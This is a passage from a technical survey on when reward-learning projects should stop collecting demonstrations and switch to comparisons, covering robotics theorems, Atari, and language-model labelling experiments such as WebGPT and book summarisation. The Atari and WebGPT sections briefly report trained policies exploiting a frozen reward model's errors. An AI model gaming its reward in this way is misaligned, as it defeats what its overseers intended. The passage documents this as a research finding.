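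An invented example shows that the inequality can fail. A user wants a robot to move either fast or slowly and either high or low, and all four combinations are equally likely. The robot can ask two questions, and the user always answers correctly. Without a demonstration, the robot asks about speed and then height, gains one bit from each answer, and learns both preferences.

Now suppose the robot first sees a demonstration that shows each of the two wishes correctly with a probability of 70 per cent. The chance that the demonstration is right on both counts is 49 per cent. Asking whether it is right on both is expected to give almost one bit of information, while asking about speed or height alone gives only 0.88, so the greedy robot asks the combined question first. (DemPref's model allows such a question if the trajectories also differ in a third feature whose weight is known.) If the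 answer is no, three combinations remain, and one more question cannot always separate them. Overall, the robot finishes unsure about one of the wishes in 30 per cent of cases, even though it received a demonstration and the same number of answers as without one.

Bıyık and colleagues tested giving a demonstration before or after the preference questions in four simulated tasks, each with 100 randomly drawn sets of true weights. They also tested a learner that received no demonstration. Starting with the demonstration consistently gave slightly more accurate weights than ending with it. The learner without a demonstration did much worse than both, especially after only a few questions. In these tasks, having a demonstration mattered much more than when it was given. The demonstration was free of errors, and the team used only one because more would have made the difference between the two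 orders very small.

Even so, other researchers have adopted the order as a default. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) cites Theorem 2 as its reason for collecting demonstrations first and preferences last.

### When to stop asking

According to Theorem 3, the robot should stop asking questions if and only if no question is worth its cost:

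$$\max_Q\big[I(\omega;q\mid Q)-c(Q)\big]<0$$

To weigh the user's time against the information gained, a designer must decide how many bits a minute of that time is worth.

The proof relies on the fact that a given question tends to become less informative as the robot learns more. So if the best question is not worth its cost now, no list of questions fixed in advance can be worth its total cost. But the robot can choose its second question after seeing the first answer, and the argument does not cover that case.

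Suppose a robot is 70 per cent sure that its user is in a hurry. Users in a hurry care only about which side the robot passes on, and other users care only about how high it carries a cup. The robot has no idea which side or height they prefer. Asking whether the user is in a hurry yields 0.88 bits of information. Asking about the side first yields 0.70, because a user who doesn't care will answer at random. Once the robot knows which kind of user it has, asking about the preference that matters to that user yields a full bit. If the rule subtracts 0.9 bits for every question, the robot stops without asking anything, because neither opening question yields that much. Yet the two questions together would yield 1.88 bits, which is more than the 1.8 subtracted.

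The rule can therefore stop too early, but continuing is right whenever a question is worth more than its cost. In simulations of four tasks, the rule stopped close to the best point on average. The researchers set the cost level using 100 simulated users and tested the rule on 100 others.

Neither theorem determines how many demonstrations to collect. Theorem 2 takes the number as given, and Theorem 3 applies only once the questions have begun. Bıyık and colleagues leave finding the best number to future research.

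### How much one demonstration was worth

The experiments give a partial answer. Palan and colleagues compared zero, one and three demonstrations in three simulated tasks and measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones. This table shows how many questions the robot needed with one demonstration and with none to reach the same accuracy.

| Task | Questions after one demonstration | Questions without a demonstration |
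|---|---|---|
| Driving on a highway | 10 | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 35 |
| Reaching with a Fetch robot arm | 10 | 20 |

The first demonstration saved 10 questions in the arm task and 25 in the landing task, so at this level of accuracy it was worth collecting if it cost less than asking that many questions. Demonstrations in the book-summary project cost far less than 10 comparisons each, but nothing suggests that a single summary would save 10 comparisons in training a language model.

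The next two demonstrations helped less reliably. They helped in the landing task, but in the driving task they helped only until the robot had asked 10 questions. In the arm task, three demonstrations did worse than one but better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the demonstrations, since good ones are harder to produce for the arm and several poor ones can make the robot confident in the wrong weights. The missing denominator may also have contributed, because it can make the robot more confident in the wrong weights even when the demonstrations are good, but the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

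The team also asked 15 people to train a physical Fetch arm both with five demonstrations and with one demonstration followed by 15 questions. These amounts had given similar accuracy in simulation. Participants judged that the robot did the task better when trained with questions, and they preferred that method for future use. Many had struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard, and after training on demonstrations alone, the robot often weighted obstacle avoidance so heavily that it did not reach for the goal. However, participants did not find the mixed method easier, and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question. The results support switching to questions early when demonstrating is difficult, but the study compared only two combinations, too few to establish which is best.

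### When demonstrations mislead the questions

A robot that learns from poor demonstrations may waste its first questions correcting what it learned. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) address this by deciding separately for each feature whether to trust the demonstrations. For example, a user teaching a robot to carry coffee may consistently avoid a laptop but pay little attention to the distance from a person. Their method keeps what the robot learned about the laptop, discards what it learned about the person, and assumes irrelevant objects have weights near zero. The questions then focus on the distance from the person.

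In two simulated tasks with 10 demonstrations each, this correction improved the reward of the trajectories that the robot ranked highest. The average gain over standard question selection was 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after 10. The largest gain in any setting was 30.8 per cent, after four questions. The benefit depends on identifying the neglected features correctly, because the method discards useful information when it mistakes a well-demonstrated feature for a neglected one.

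These results suggest that a task may not have a single switching point. Demonstrations may already have taught one aspect well while another still needs comparisons, so researchers who only count demonstrations can overlook what hasn't been learned.

Merker and colleagues also checked whether answering questions was less work than guiding a robot by hand. Twelve people who answered questions reported much lower physical demand than 12 others who had guided a robot in an earlier study (3.8 against 31.7 on a standard workload scale). Overall workload was 17.4 against 24.2, but the difference was not statistically significant, and most of it disappeared when the researchers left out physical demand. Since writing a response takes little physical effort, this advantage probably does not carry over to language models.

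### Atari games

DemPref assumes that the robot can find good trajectories once it knows the reward. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the learner also had to discover how to play. An expert game tester demonstrated three to nine episodes of each of nine games. The policy learned to imitate them and then played by itself. An annotator compared 1.7-second clips, and RL trained the policy on the learned reward as new comparisons arrived.

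The table gives approximate scores for runs with 6,800 comparisons. A program made these comparisons using the true game score, which the policy never received. The runs in the last column also used automatic comparisons that always ranked a clip from a demonstration above one from the early policy.

| Game | Demonstrator's average | Comparisons only | Demonstrations and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
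| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |
| Hero | 71,023 | no gain from more comparisons | 35,000 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |

Demonstrations made the greatest difference in the first four games. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player must do many things correctly before scoring, so a policy that starts from scratch produces only equally worthless clips. Coverage theory predicts this cold start. In Enduro, the policy trained only on comparisons far surpassed the demonstrator, and adding demonstrations lowered its score. A skilled demonstrator was not always enough. The Seaquest expert scored 74,374, but the policy never learned to surface for air, partly because the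 researchers had removed the signal that a game had ended.

A fifth of the demonstrations, typically one episode, improved results significantly, and half gave scores similar to the full set. The full set for Montezuma's Revenge is about 20 minutes of play. In Q*bert, demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons took roughly three hours of human time and beat 6,800 comparisons alone, which take about nine hours at the team's rate of 750 an hour. Across the games, demonstrations typically halved the time needed to reach a given level.

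Adding comparisons to imitation improved the score in every game except Private Eye, and the smallest set, 1,133 comparisons, was enough to improve it in six of the nine games. In Private Eye, adding comparisons greatly reduced the score unless the team also used the automatic comparisons. The automatic comparisons reduced the score in Breakout, where the demonstrations were poor.

Human annotators were less reliable than the program. Ibarz and colleagues hired contractors to compare clips in some runs. Agents trained on the contractors' comparisons did better than those trained on the program's only in Beamrider, and did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators marked down clips in which the character died, although the game does not penalise death, and the policy became passive. The time savings above were measured mostly with simulated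 answers, so they may overstate what a team would gain from the same number of human answers.

The results also give a reason not to collect all the comparisons at the moment of switching. When the team froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new policy on it, the policy exploited the model's errors in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, a problem known as overoptimization. The researchers saw no lasting exploitation when annotators kept supplying comparisons during training, because the annotators could mark down such behaviour as soon as it appeared.

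### Choosing the next label

A learner can work out which kind of label would be most useful next instead of following a fixed order. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) models every label the same way, as a choice from a set of options. A comparison is a choice between two trajectories, and a demonstration is a choice among all the trajectories the person could have performed. The learner estimates the expected information from each and asks for the one with more. In small simulated environments, demonstrations were best early on, when the learner knew little about the reward, and comparisons were best later.

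Ghosal and colleagues reject collecting demonstrations before comparisons as a general rule, because comparisons can be more informative when people make many mistakes. The learner also needs an accurate estimate of how reliable the person is. Overestimating reliability is worse than underestimating it, because it leads the learner to treat mistakes as strong evidence of what the person wants. They suggest first giving people a known goal and measuring how well they demonstrate and compare. In simulation, five labels for each of four known goals were enough for a useful estimate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that reliability can change as people tire, so the best kind of label may change during a project.

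Ghosal and colleagues' result does not contradict Theorem 2, which assumes that the demonstrations will be collected in any case and covers only where they should go in the order. The researchers ask whether a demonstration is the best next label to request.

*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) accounts for the cost of each type of question. Its robot can ask for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections to its own trajectory, or approval or disapproval. It finds the most informative question of each type, divides that question's expected information by the logarithm of the type's cost, and asks the question with the highest result. When costs were ignored, the robot asked for one demonstration and then switched to comparisons in all three tasks that allowed demonstrations, though it occasionally returned to demonstrations in the landing task. Including costs led it to ask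 for approval or disapproval more often.

The logarithm makes this different from choosing the most information per unit of cost. Fitzgerald and colleagues set the cost of a demonstration at 20 and that of a comparison at 10. Judged by information per unit of cost, a demonstration should need twice the information to be preferred, but under their formula it needs only 1.3 times as much. The result also depends on the units. If the costs were 20 and 10 minutes, measuring them in seconds would lower the requirement to 1.1 times. *Beyond Labels* (2026) avoids both problems by dividing expected information by expected cost, but it chooses between forms of ranking and selection and does not include demonstrations.

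INQUIRE learned more accurate rewards on average than a version of DemPref with three demonstrations. The gap was clearest when the robot had to ask every question from the same starting position, where a second demonstration would be much like the first. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of choosing the type of label, because this version of DemPref still used volume removal to select its questions. The simulated teacher also never made mistakes, which favours demonstrations if Ghosal and colleagues' reasoning applies.

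### What changes with language models

The biggest difference between a DemPref robot and a language model is that the robot uses labels only to learn the reward. A planner or simulator can then find a good trajectory, and the robot can show good and bad trajectories from the first question. A language model also has to learn to produce good responses. Demonstrations help with this, but no formula for information about $\omega$ includes that help. The Atari experiments capture this benefit, so they are the better guide to language models, although a pretrained language model starts with much more ability than an untrained game player.

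Pretraining may also reduce the value of the first demonstration. DemPref starts with no information about which features matter, so one demonstration rules out many possibilities. But a pretrained language model can already produce plausible answers to many prompts, and it may learn very little from a demonstration of something it already does well.

The information is much harder to calculate for a language model. DemPref tracks a handful of weights on features that a designer has chosen, while a language model's reward model has millions or billions of parameters and no agreed list of features. The Atari team had this problem even with a small neural network, where choosing clips by the reward model's estimated uncertainty was no better than choosing them at random. Even an exact calculation would measure knowledge of the reward rather than the quality of the final policy, because it would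 count a bit of information about a feature that never changes the model's behaviour as much as a bit about one that often does.

Theorem 2 also treats demonstrations as passive, meaning that the robot does not choose what they show. A language-model team can wait to see which prompts the model fails on and then pay for demonstrations of only those, so a late demonstration may be more informative than an early one. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that when a learner can actively request several kinds of data, the best order may depend on how informative each kind is and how much it costs.

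These methods also learn what one person wants and can adjust after every answer. Language-model labels come from many people who disagree, and they often arrive in weekly batches. A team could choose between demonstrations and comparisons for each batch, but it would have to commit to hundreds or thousands of labels before learning whether the choice was right.

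## Language-model experiments with human labels

A language-model team cannot calculate what its model will learn from the next label, so the evidence has to come from training models on different mixes of demonstrations and comparisons and asking people to judge the results. Few researchers have paid for enough human labels of both kinds to do this. The closest attempts, from 2020 to 2023, used models much weaker than today's, so their numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Their design flaws still matter because some recent studies share them.

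### Free demonstrations, expensive comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues collected about 123,000 Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters, and used nearly all of them for SFT. They then paid labellers for about 65,000 comparisons. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on both datasets to the posters' own 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times larger trained only with SFT. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on both was preferred about 70 per cent of the time, or 65 per cent after correcting for the greater length of its summaries. Length also explained about a third of its lead over an SFT-only model of the same size.

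The Reddit summaries were free, but trained labellers, monitored and coached by the researchers, spent thousands of hours on the comparisons. A fair test would have had labellers spend a similar amount of time writing good summaries, but Stiennon and colleagues decided against this because it was "prohibitively expensive". Their result shows that careful comparisons can improve a model that has already learned from a large, uneven set of demonstrations.

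In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) later hired experienced annotators to write new summaries of posts from the same dataset, with the same 48-token limit. Evaluators preferred the new summaries to the Reddit ones 72 per cent of the time, which gives an idea of how weak the Reddit summaries were. The best model of 2020 had beaten the Reddit summaries by about the same margin, although the two teams used different judges and posts. A model could therefore beat the Reddit summaries comfortably without writing better than a careful person.

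### The book-summary experiment

Wu and colleagues ran the missing test a year later, with many of the same labellers. Their project aimed to summarise whole novels by summarising short passages and then summarising the summaries. To save labeller time, they tested demonstrations against comparisons only on passages from the start of each book. Each passage was about 600 tokens long, and its summary could have at most 128 tokens. The labellers followed the same guidelines whether writing or judging summaries: include what is important, be accurate and be clear.

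The researchers trained three SFT policies from a 6-billion-parameter model in the GPT-3 family, using a quarter, half and all of roughly 20,000 demonstrations. They sampled pairs of summaries from the quarter and half policies for labellers to compare, collecting about as many comparisons for each policy as it had demonstrations. For each of these two policies, they then trained a reward model on its comparisons and ran one round of RL starting from that policy.

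Sampling temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. In the test, the SFT policies generated summaries at a temperature of 0.6, because labellers had rated a 6-billion-parameter SFT model best at around that setting. The RL policies ran at zero, with no randomness.

A model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. A model trained on 10,000 of each clearly beat one trained on 20,000 demonstrations. The table converts these amounts into labelling hours, at 6.5 minutes per demonstration and either 1.8 minutes (measured) or 2.3 minutes (estimated) per comparison.

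| Labels | Hours at 1.8 minutes per comparison | Hours at 2.3 minutes per comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 demonstrations | 1,083 | 1,083 | about equal to the next row |
| 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons | 692 | 733 | about equal to the row above |
| 20,000 demonstrations | 2,167 | 2,167 | clearly worse than the next row |
| 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons | 1,383 | 1,467 | clearly better than the row above |

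At both scales, the mixed set took about a third less time than demonstrations alone. If labellers had read a new passage for each comparison instead of making three per passage, each comparison would have taken 4 minutes. The mixed sets would then have taken 875 and 1,750 hours, still about a fifth less than demonstrations alone.

Measuring effort in hours instead of labels makes the apparent switching point earlier. In the smaller test, both models started with the same 5,000 demonstrations, then one received 5,000 more demonstrations and the other received 5,000 comparisons. The two improved by about the same amount, but the additional demonstrations took 542 hours and the comparisons took 150 to 192. Comparisons therefore gave about three times as much improvement per hour, although they gave more improvement per label only in the larger test. A team should have switched to comparisons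 by the time it had 5,000 demonstrations, and perhaps much earlier.

No model in the experiment was trained on equal hours of demonstrations and comparisons. In the 542 hours spent on the second 5,000 demonstrations, labellers could have made 14,000 to 18,000 comparisons, starting from the same policy. If comparisons beyond the first 5,000 were still useful, their advantage would have been larger in an equal-hours test than in the published one.

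### How much supports the quality threshold

Wu and colleagues inferred the quality threshold from two starting points, one ratio of comparisons to demonstrations, one task, one model size and one round of RL. Every run had at least 5,000 demonstrations. Comparisons were already more useful per hour of labelling at that point, so the experiment included no policy for which demonstrations would have been the better use of labellers' time. Such policies may well exist, as the cold starts in Atari games suggest, but this experiment cannot show how good a policy must be before comparisons become more useful.

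The design also changed several things at once. The larger mixed model had a better starting policy than the smaller one, but it also had twice as many comparisons, which may have produced a much better reward model. The SFT baseline was also easier to beat, because SFT gained less from the second 10,000 demonstrations than from earlier ones, as the researchers point out. A run with 5,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons, and another with those numbers reversed, would have helped to separate these explanations. If the quality of the starting policy is what matters, 5,000 comparisons should produce a larger gain from the better policy than they did from the weaker one.

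Some features of the experiment probably put comparisons at a disadvantage. With three comparisons per passage, 5,000 comparisons covered only about 1,700 passages, while 5,000 demonstrations covered one passage each. The three comparisons also overlapped, since three summaries can be ranked in only six ways. A full ranking therefore carries at most $\log_2 6 = 2.58$ bits, rather than the three bits from three independent choices. Reward modelling also worked less well on book passages than it had on Reddit posts, which the team partly attributed to the longer texts.

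Model size may also matter. When labellers judged summaries of whole books, RL improved on SFT by a large margin at 175 billion parameters and by a smaller one at 6 billion. These models were trained on different data from the models in the label experiment, so this is only weak evidence that a larger model might justify an earlier switch.

Labelling hours also don't include compute time. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter model with RL. A team with patient labellers and few GPUs could reasonably keep collecting demonstrations for longer than the table suggests.

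The figure of 5,000 is out of date. The experiment used a GPT-3-era model with no training beyond pretraining, so the demonstrations had to teach it what a summary of a passage should look like. A current model can usually write a competent summary without any demonstrations. If the threshold for switching is a level of quality, a current model may already exceed it on summarisation, but a specialised task could still require thousands of demonstrations.

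### WebGPT

In the book project, a comparison took less than a third as long as a demonstration. The gap was much smaller in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), where GPT-3 models learned to answer questions by searching the web. The models issued text commands to search, follow links and quote passages, then wrote an answer with references. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

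The browsing task needed some demonstrations from the start, because a pretrained model has not learned which commands the browser accepts. Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,000 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons, and used about 16,000 of the comparisons to train reward models. A demonstration took around 15 minutes and a comparison around 10. Comparisons were slow because labellers had to read both answers and their references, and were asked to judge whether the references supported each claim. Despite this scrutiny, two labellers agreed only 73 per cent of the time.

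At these rates, the team spent about 1,550 hours on demonstrations and 3,600 on comparisons, so comparisons took 70 per cent of the labelling time. A comparison had to improve the model at least two-thirds as much as a demonstration to be worth the time it took.

The researchers varied the amount of each kind of data. Doubling the demonstrations raised the policy's score from a separate reward model by about 0.13. Doubling the comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy at predicting human choices by about 1.8 percentage points. The switching rule can't compare these gains directly because they measure different things. A difference of 0.13 in reward means that people should prefer the better policy about 53 per cent of the time, since $\sigma(0.13)\approx 0.53$. A more accurate reward model should also lead to a better policy, but the experiment did not measure how much better. Stiennon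 and colleagues had reported an accuracy gain of about 1.1 percentage points per doubling of comparisons, which has the same limitation.

Human preferences between the finished models give a rougher but more useful comparison. The 175-billion-parameter model trained with RL beat the SFT model 58 per cent of the time. On the reward scale, this is a lead of

$$\ln\frac{0.58}{0.42}\approx 0.32$$

At 0.13 per doubling, SFT would need about two and a half more doublings to gain as much, going from 6,000 demonstrations to about 33,500. Writing the extra demonstrations would take nearly 6,900 hours. The 16,000 comparisons used to train the reward model took about 2,700 hours, so they look like the better use of labeling time.

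This calculation assumes that the trend continues far beyond the data, and it is very sensitive to the preference rate. If the true rate were 55 per cent instead of 58, the extra demonstrations would take about 2,900 hours, only slightly longer than the comparisons took. WebGPT therefore provides weaker support for switching than the book experiment, as one would expect when comparisons are slow to make.

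The same comparisons helped more when the team used them for best-of-64 sampling, in which the SFT model writes 64 answers and the reward model picks one. People preferred these answers to those of the plain SFT model 68 per cent of the time, and adding RL brought little further benefit. Nakano and colleagues suggest that a model with many attempts can visit more websites and evaluate afterwards which visits were useful. They also suspect that the reward model was easier for RL to exploit because most of its training data came from SFT and best-of-n policies. Best-of-64 sampling requires the model to produce 64 answers for every question, so the value of a comparison depends partly on how much computing power the developer will use when the model is in service.

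### Weak SFT baselines

The lead of 58 per cent was larger at first. Nakano and colleagues report that tuning the SFT model's sampling temperature and number of passes through the data "closed much of the gap we originally saw". Without this tuning, they would have credited comparisons with improvements that better SFT could have achieved with the existing demonstrations, at no extra labelling cost.

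The number of passes over the demonstrations is easy to get wrong, because held-out loss is a poor guide to when to stop. The WebGPT team trained its SFT models for two to five passes and chose when to stop mainly by the reward model's score. Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 passes, and the Reddit and book projects each used one.

The SFT models in the book experiment may therefore have been undertrained. The effect on the result is unclear, because the RL runs started from the same SFT policies and would also have benefited from better ones. Extra SFT passes would shrink the advantage of comparisons if they taught the model some of what it later learned from comparisons, but the advantage could stay the same or grow if they mainly improved the starting point for RL.

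Better demonstrations can also strengthen SFT, and Scheurer and colleagues tested this with newly written summaries. For each of 5,000 posts, one annotator wrote a summary and compared two model-written summaries, giving equal numbers of careful demonstrations and comparisons. After SFT on all 5,000 human summaries, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters beat human-written summaries of new posts 28.9 per cent of the time. The best fine-tuned model reached 31.3 per cent, and best-of-64 sampling with a reward model trained on comparisons did better.

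That seems to favour comparisons at equal numbers of labels, but the starting models were different. The 64 samples came from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions and that outside researchers could not fine-tune. On its own, it won 22.5 per cent of the time, so it did not start ahead of the SFT model in quality, but it got 64 attempts at each summary while the SFT model got one. The researchers spent about $40,000 in total on data collection and human evaluation, but they do not say how long each kind of label took.

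The SFT results also show that better demonstrations don't always make a much better model. SFT on summaries from the instruction-trained model gave a win rate of 27.3 per cent, which is within the margin of error of the 28.9 per cent from human summaries. SFT did best on summaries that a model had revised in response to written human criticism, although people rated the human summaries higher than the revised ones. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that the model found the revised summaries easier to imitate. A strong SFT baseline may therefore need demonstrations that are both well written and easy for the model to imitate.

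More recent studies often use a much weaker baseline, which is SFT on the preferred response in each pair of a comparison dataset. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) did this with UltraFeedback, a popular dataset whose responses come from language models. On AlpacaEval, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters scored below 2 per cent after SFT, with or without a correction for length. After DPO, it scored between 9 and 17 per cent. According to the paper, SFT did poorly because UltraFeedback was designed for learning from comparisons, so its preferred responses are poor material for SFT.

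*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) created this contrast deliberately by keeping only UltraFeedback responses from weak models and using them to train stronger Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. SFT on the preferred responses made the Llama models worse, while DPO on the same pairs made them better. This supports Lambert's point that a model can learn from pairs of poor responses. The result offers little guidance on when to stop collecting demonstrations, because no team would pay people to write demonstrations worse than the model's own answers.

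### Later tests of human time

No later study appears to have repeated the book experiment, with the same labellers producing both kinds of data, several dataset sizes and a record of the hours spent. The closest is *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), by a different group. Its models answered ambiguous factual questions in about 65 words, using passages supplied with each question.

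The researchers first ran SFT on T5-large, a small model, using 1,000 human answers. For each of the remaining 2,853 training questions, workers compared four of the model's answers, which gave six pairs and took about 6 minutes per question. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and ran RL. As a reference, they also ran SFT on human answers to all 3,853 questions. The creators of the question dataset had reported that each answer took about 15 minutes to write.

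The study also tried another kind of label, in which workers marked the errors in a single answer. This again took about 6 minutes per question. The researchers then trained separate reward models for irrelevance, factual errors and missing information. The table gives the hours that these rates imply and the scores from the three reward models. Higher scores are better. The first two scores are shares of text free of errors, and the third has no fixed scale.

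| Labels | Hours | Relevance | Factual accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 demonstrations | 250 | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 |
| 3,853 demonstrations | 963 | 0.508 | 0.756 | 0.044 |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then comparisons | 535 | 0.482 | 0.781 | 0.101 |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then marked errors | 535 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 |

Almost quadrupling the number of demonstrations hardly changed relevance or factual accuracy. The comparisons took 285 hours, compared with 713 for the extra demonstrations, and improved accuracy and completeness more. But they made the answers less relevant, and human evaluators found more irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text than in the original SFT model's answers. Whether a team should have switched after 1,000 demonstrations therefore depends on how much it values accuracy over relevance.

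Comparisons produced this mixed result even though the reward model trained on them predicted human choices correctly only 57 per cent of the time. The result suggests that comparisons can become worthwhile well before 5,000 demonstrations when the answers are short and the facts are supplied. The figures for hours are less reliable than those for the book summaries, because different people wrote the answers and made the comparisons, and the figure for writing time comes from another team. The study also tested only one way to divide the labels.

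Marking errors did better than comparing answers on all three scores and took the same time. The scores overstate this advantage because the model trained with marked errors had learned to raise them. But human evaluators also found its answers more accurate and more complete than those of the model trained on 3,853 demonstrations. A team that is ready to stop collecting demonstrations may therefore do better to collect marked errors than comparisons.

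Researchers have since tested many more ways to divide a budget, but often with labels from a language model. These labels cost money but require no human labor.

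## Experiments that divide a fixed labelling budget

When labels are cheap, researchers can divide the same budget in many ways and train a model on each division. This is the most direct way to find out when to switch, but it is still uncommon. Developers usually report how much their whole training process improved a model, and *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that they rarely isolate how much the second stage added beyond training on demonstrations.

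Raghavendra and colleagues carried out the most direct study so far, with more than 1,000 training runs across four tasks and separate models for each task. They imagined a team that has prompts for one task but no labels, and simulated buying labels by using existing datasets and new labels from GPT-4o.

| Task | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Measure of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | Summaries by the posters | Human choices between summaries | How often GPT-4o prefers the model's summary to the poster's |
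| Helpfulness | The best-rated answer to each prompt | The best-rated and worst-rated answers to each prompt | How often GPT-4o prefers the model's answer to a reference answer |
| Following instructions | Synthetic answers from Tülu 3, an open training project | Synthetic pairs from Tülu 3 | Accuracy on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey precise instructions |
| School mathematics | GPT-4o's solutions, if the final answer was right | Solutions by a Llama model, scored by GPT-4o | Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of word problems |

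The researchers ran the main experiments on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion, and repeated them on versions as small as 1 billion. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 labels. For each budget, 100, 75, 50, 25 or 0 per cent of the labels went to SFT and the rest to DPO. The researchers also tried KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad, and found similar patterns.

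With fewer than about 1,000 labels in total, using only demonstrations worked best. As the budget grew, the best results came from giving a larger share to comparisons, often about three for every demonstration. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 labels with 25 per cent demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with 75 per cent demonstrations.

The smaller set contained 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons. The larger set had more of both, with 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons, yet it did not produce a better model. A team that kept collecting demonstrations after the first 1,250 would have gained almost nothing from them on these three tasks. Even 1,250 may have been more than necessary, because the main experiments tested no demonstration share between zero and 25 per cent.

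The training settings may explain part of this. Raghavendra and colleagues used the same SFT learning rate for every budget. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) reports that a lower SFT learning rate raised two models' final scores by 5 and 6 percentage points after SimPO training. At a fixed rate, more demonstrations mean more updates, which may push the model too far from its pretrained state. With better settings, the later demonstrations might have helped more.

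Comparisons also helped less in mathematics than the 5,000-label result suggests. Even the best division there improved only modestly on SFT alone.

### Cold start

Small SFT shares worked well, but training only on comparisons did not. Smaller models trained this way improved little or not at all on any task. Larger models eventually improved at summarising and following instructions, but made only modest progress in mathematics.

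To test how few demonstrations are enough, Raghavendra and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 a budget of 10,000 labels and allocated 10, 1 or 0 per cent of it to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations. In mathematics, allocating even less than 10 per cent to SFT improved results by 15 to 20 per cent compared with allocating none. The benefit was more gradual for instruction following.

The researchers then read answers to 50 of the test problems and checked whether each was correct, reasoned in several steps and followed the required format. The base model, which had only been pretrained, often replied with a word or phrase even when the prompt asked for steps. After training on 10,000 comparisons, it reasoned in steps more often, but it did not learn the format and its accuracy hardly rose. A model trained on 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 comparisons was much better at following the format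 and answering correctly.

In one problem, a pair of heels costs $33, a second pair costs twice as much, and the two pairs together cost $5 less than a pair of boots, so the boots cost $104. The base model answered $200. The model trained on 1,000 demonstrations set out clear steps but subtracted the $5 instead of adding it and got $94. The model trained on 10,000 comparisons and no demonstrations numbered its lines and kept repeating the same meaningless sum. The model trained on both demonstrations and comparisons got $104.

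The answer lengths are consistent with this. The training solutions averaged 457 characters, while the model's answers averaged 568 characters after training on comparisons alone and 446 after training on both demonstrations and comparisons.

DPO's drift penalty offers a partial explanation. The comparisons favour step-by-step solutions, but the base model rarely writes them, and the penalty discourages the policy from moving far from the base model. Demonstrations directly raise the probability of such solutions before DPO begins. The penalty is probably not the whole problem, because weakening it by lowering $\beta$ raised mathematics scores only slightly.

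The budget in the mathematics experiment also left out 1,000 demonstrations. These had been used to train the Llama model that wrote the solutions being compared, so even the runs with "no" demonstrations depended on them. A team starting from nothing would have to compare answers from the base model. Labellers would then see few good solutions, which would make the cold start worse, but the pairs would be closer to what the model itself writes, which usually makes comparisons more useful.

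Several later studies found the same problem with RL. In *BAGEN* (2026), models had to estimate, as a range, how much more of a budget a task would need. Models that began RL without SFT never reliably learned to write a range, and ended up calling every task impossible. In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026), models learned to summarise what a user likes, and their reward did not rise steadily without SFT.

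*How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) divided 20,000 examples between SFT and RL to train a model to predict what proteins do. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.77 with RL alone, 0.95 with 20 per cent of the examples used for SFT, 0.92 with 40 per cent and 0.93 with 50 per cent. The first 4,000 demonstrations clearly improved the score, but there was no steady trend as the SFT share rose further.

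How well preference training works from a cold start, without SFT, seems to depend on whether the model must learn an unfamiliar kind of answer from the comparisons. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found that DPO without SFT could compete with SFT when the preferred and rejected responses were the right and wrong class labels, so each comparison contained the whole correct answer. The method also matters, since *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) reports that DPO needed an SFT model to start from, while ORPO, which combines imitation and preference learning in one stage, seemed to depend less on one.

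### How much the exact share matters

Wang and colleagues followed up the 2025 study using many of the same datasets. They tested models with up to 14 billion parameters and added GRPO, an RL method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. For most tasks, 55 to 75 per cent of the possible range of shares achieved at least 90 per cent of the best score. Choosing a 40 per cent share when 25 per cent is best may therefore lower the score very little.

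In some cases, though, how the budget was divided made little difference because training raised scores only slightly. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters scored about 2.0 on helpfulness before any training and about 2.3 at the larger budgets. The untrained model already scored 87 per cent as high as the trained one, so almost any division would look nearly optimal.

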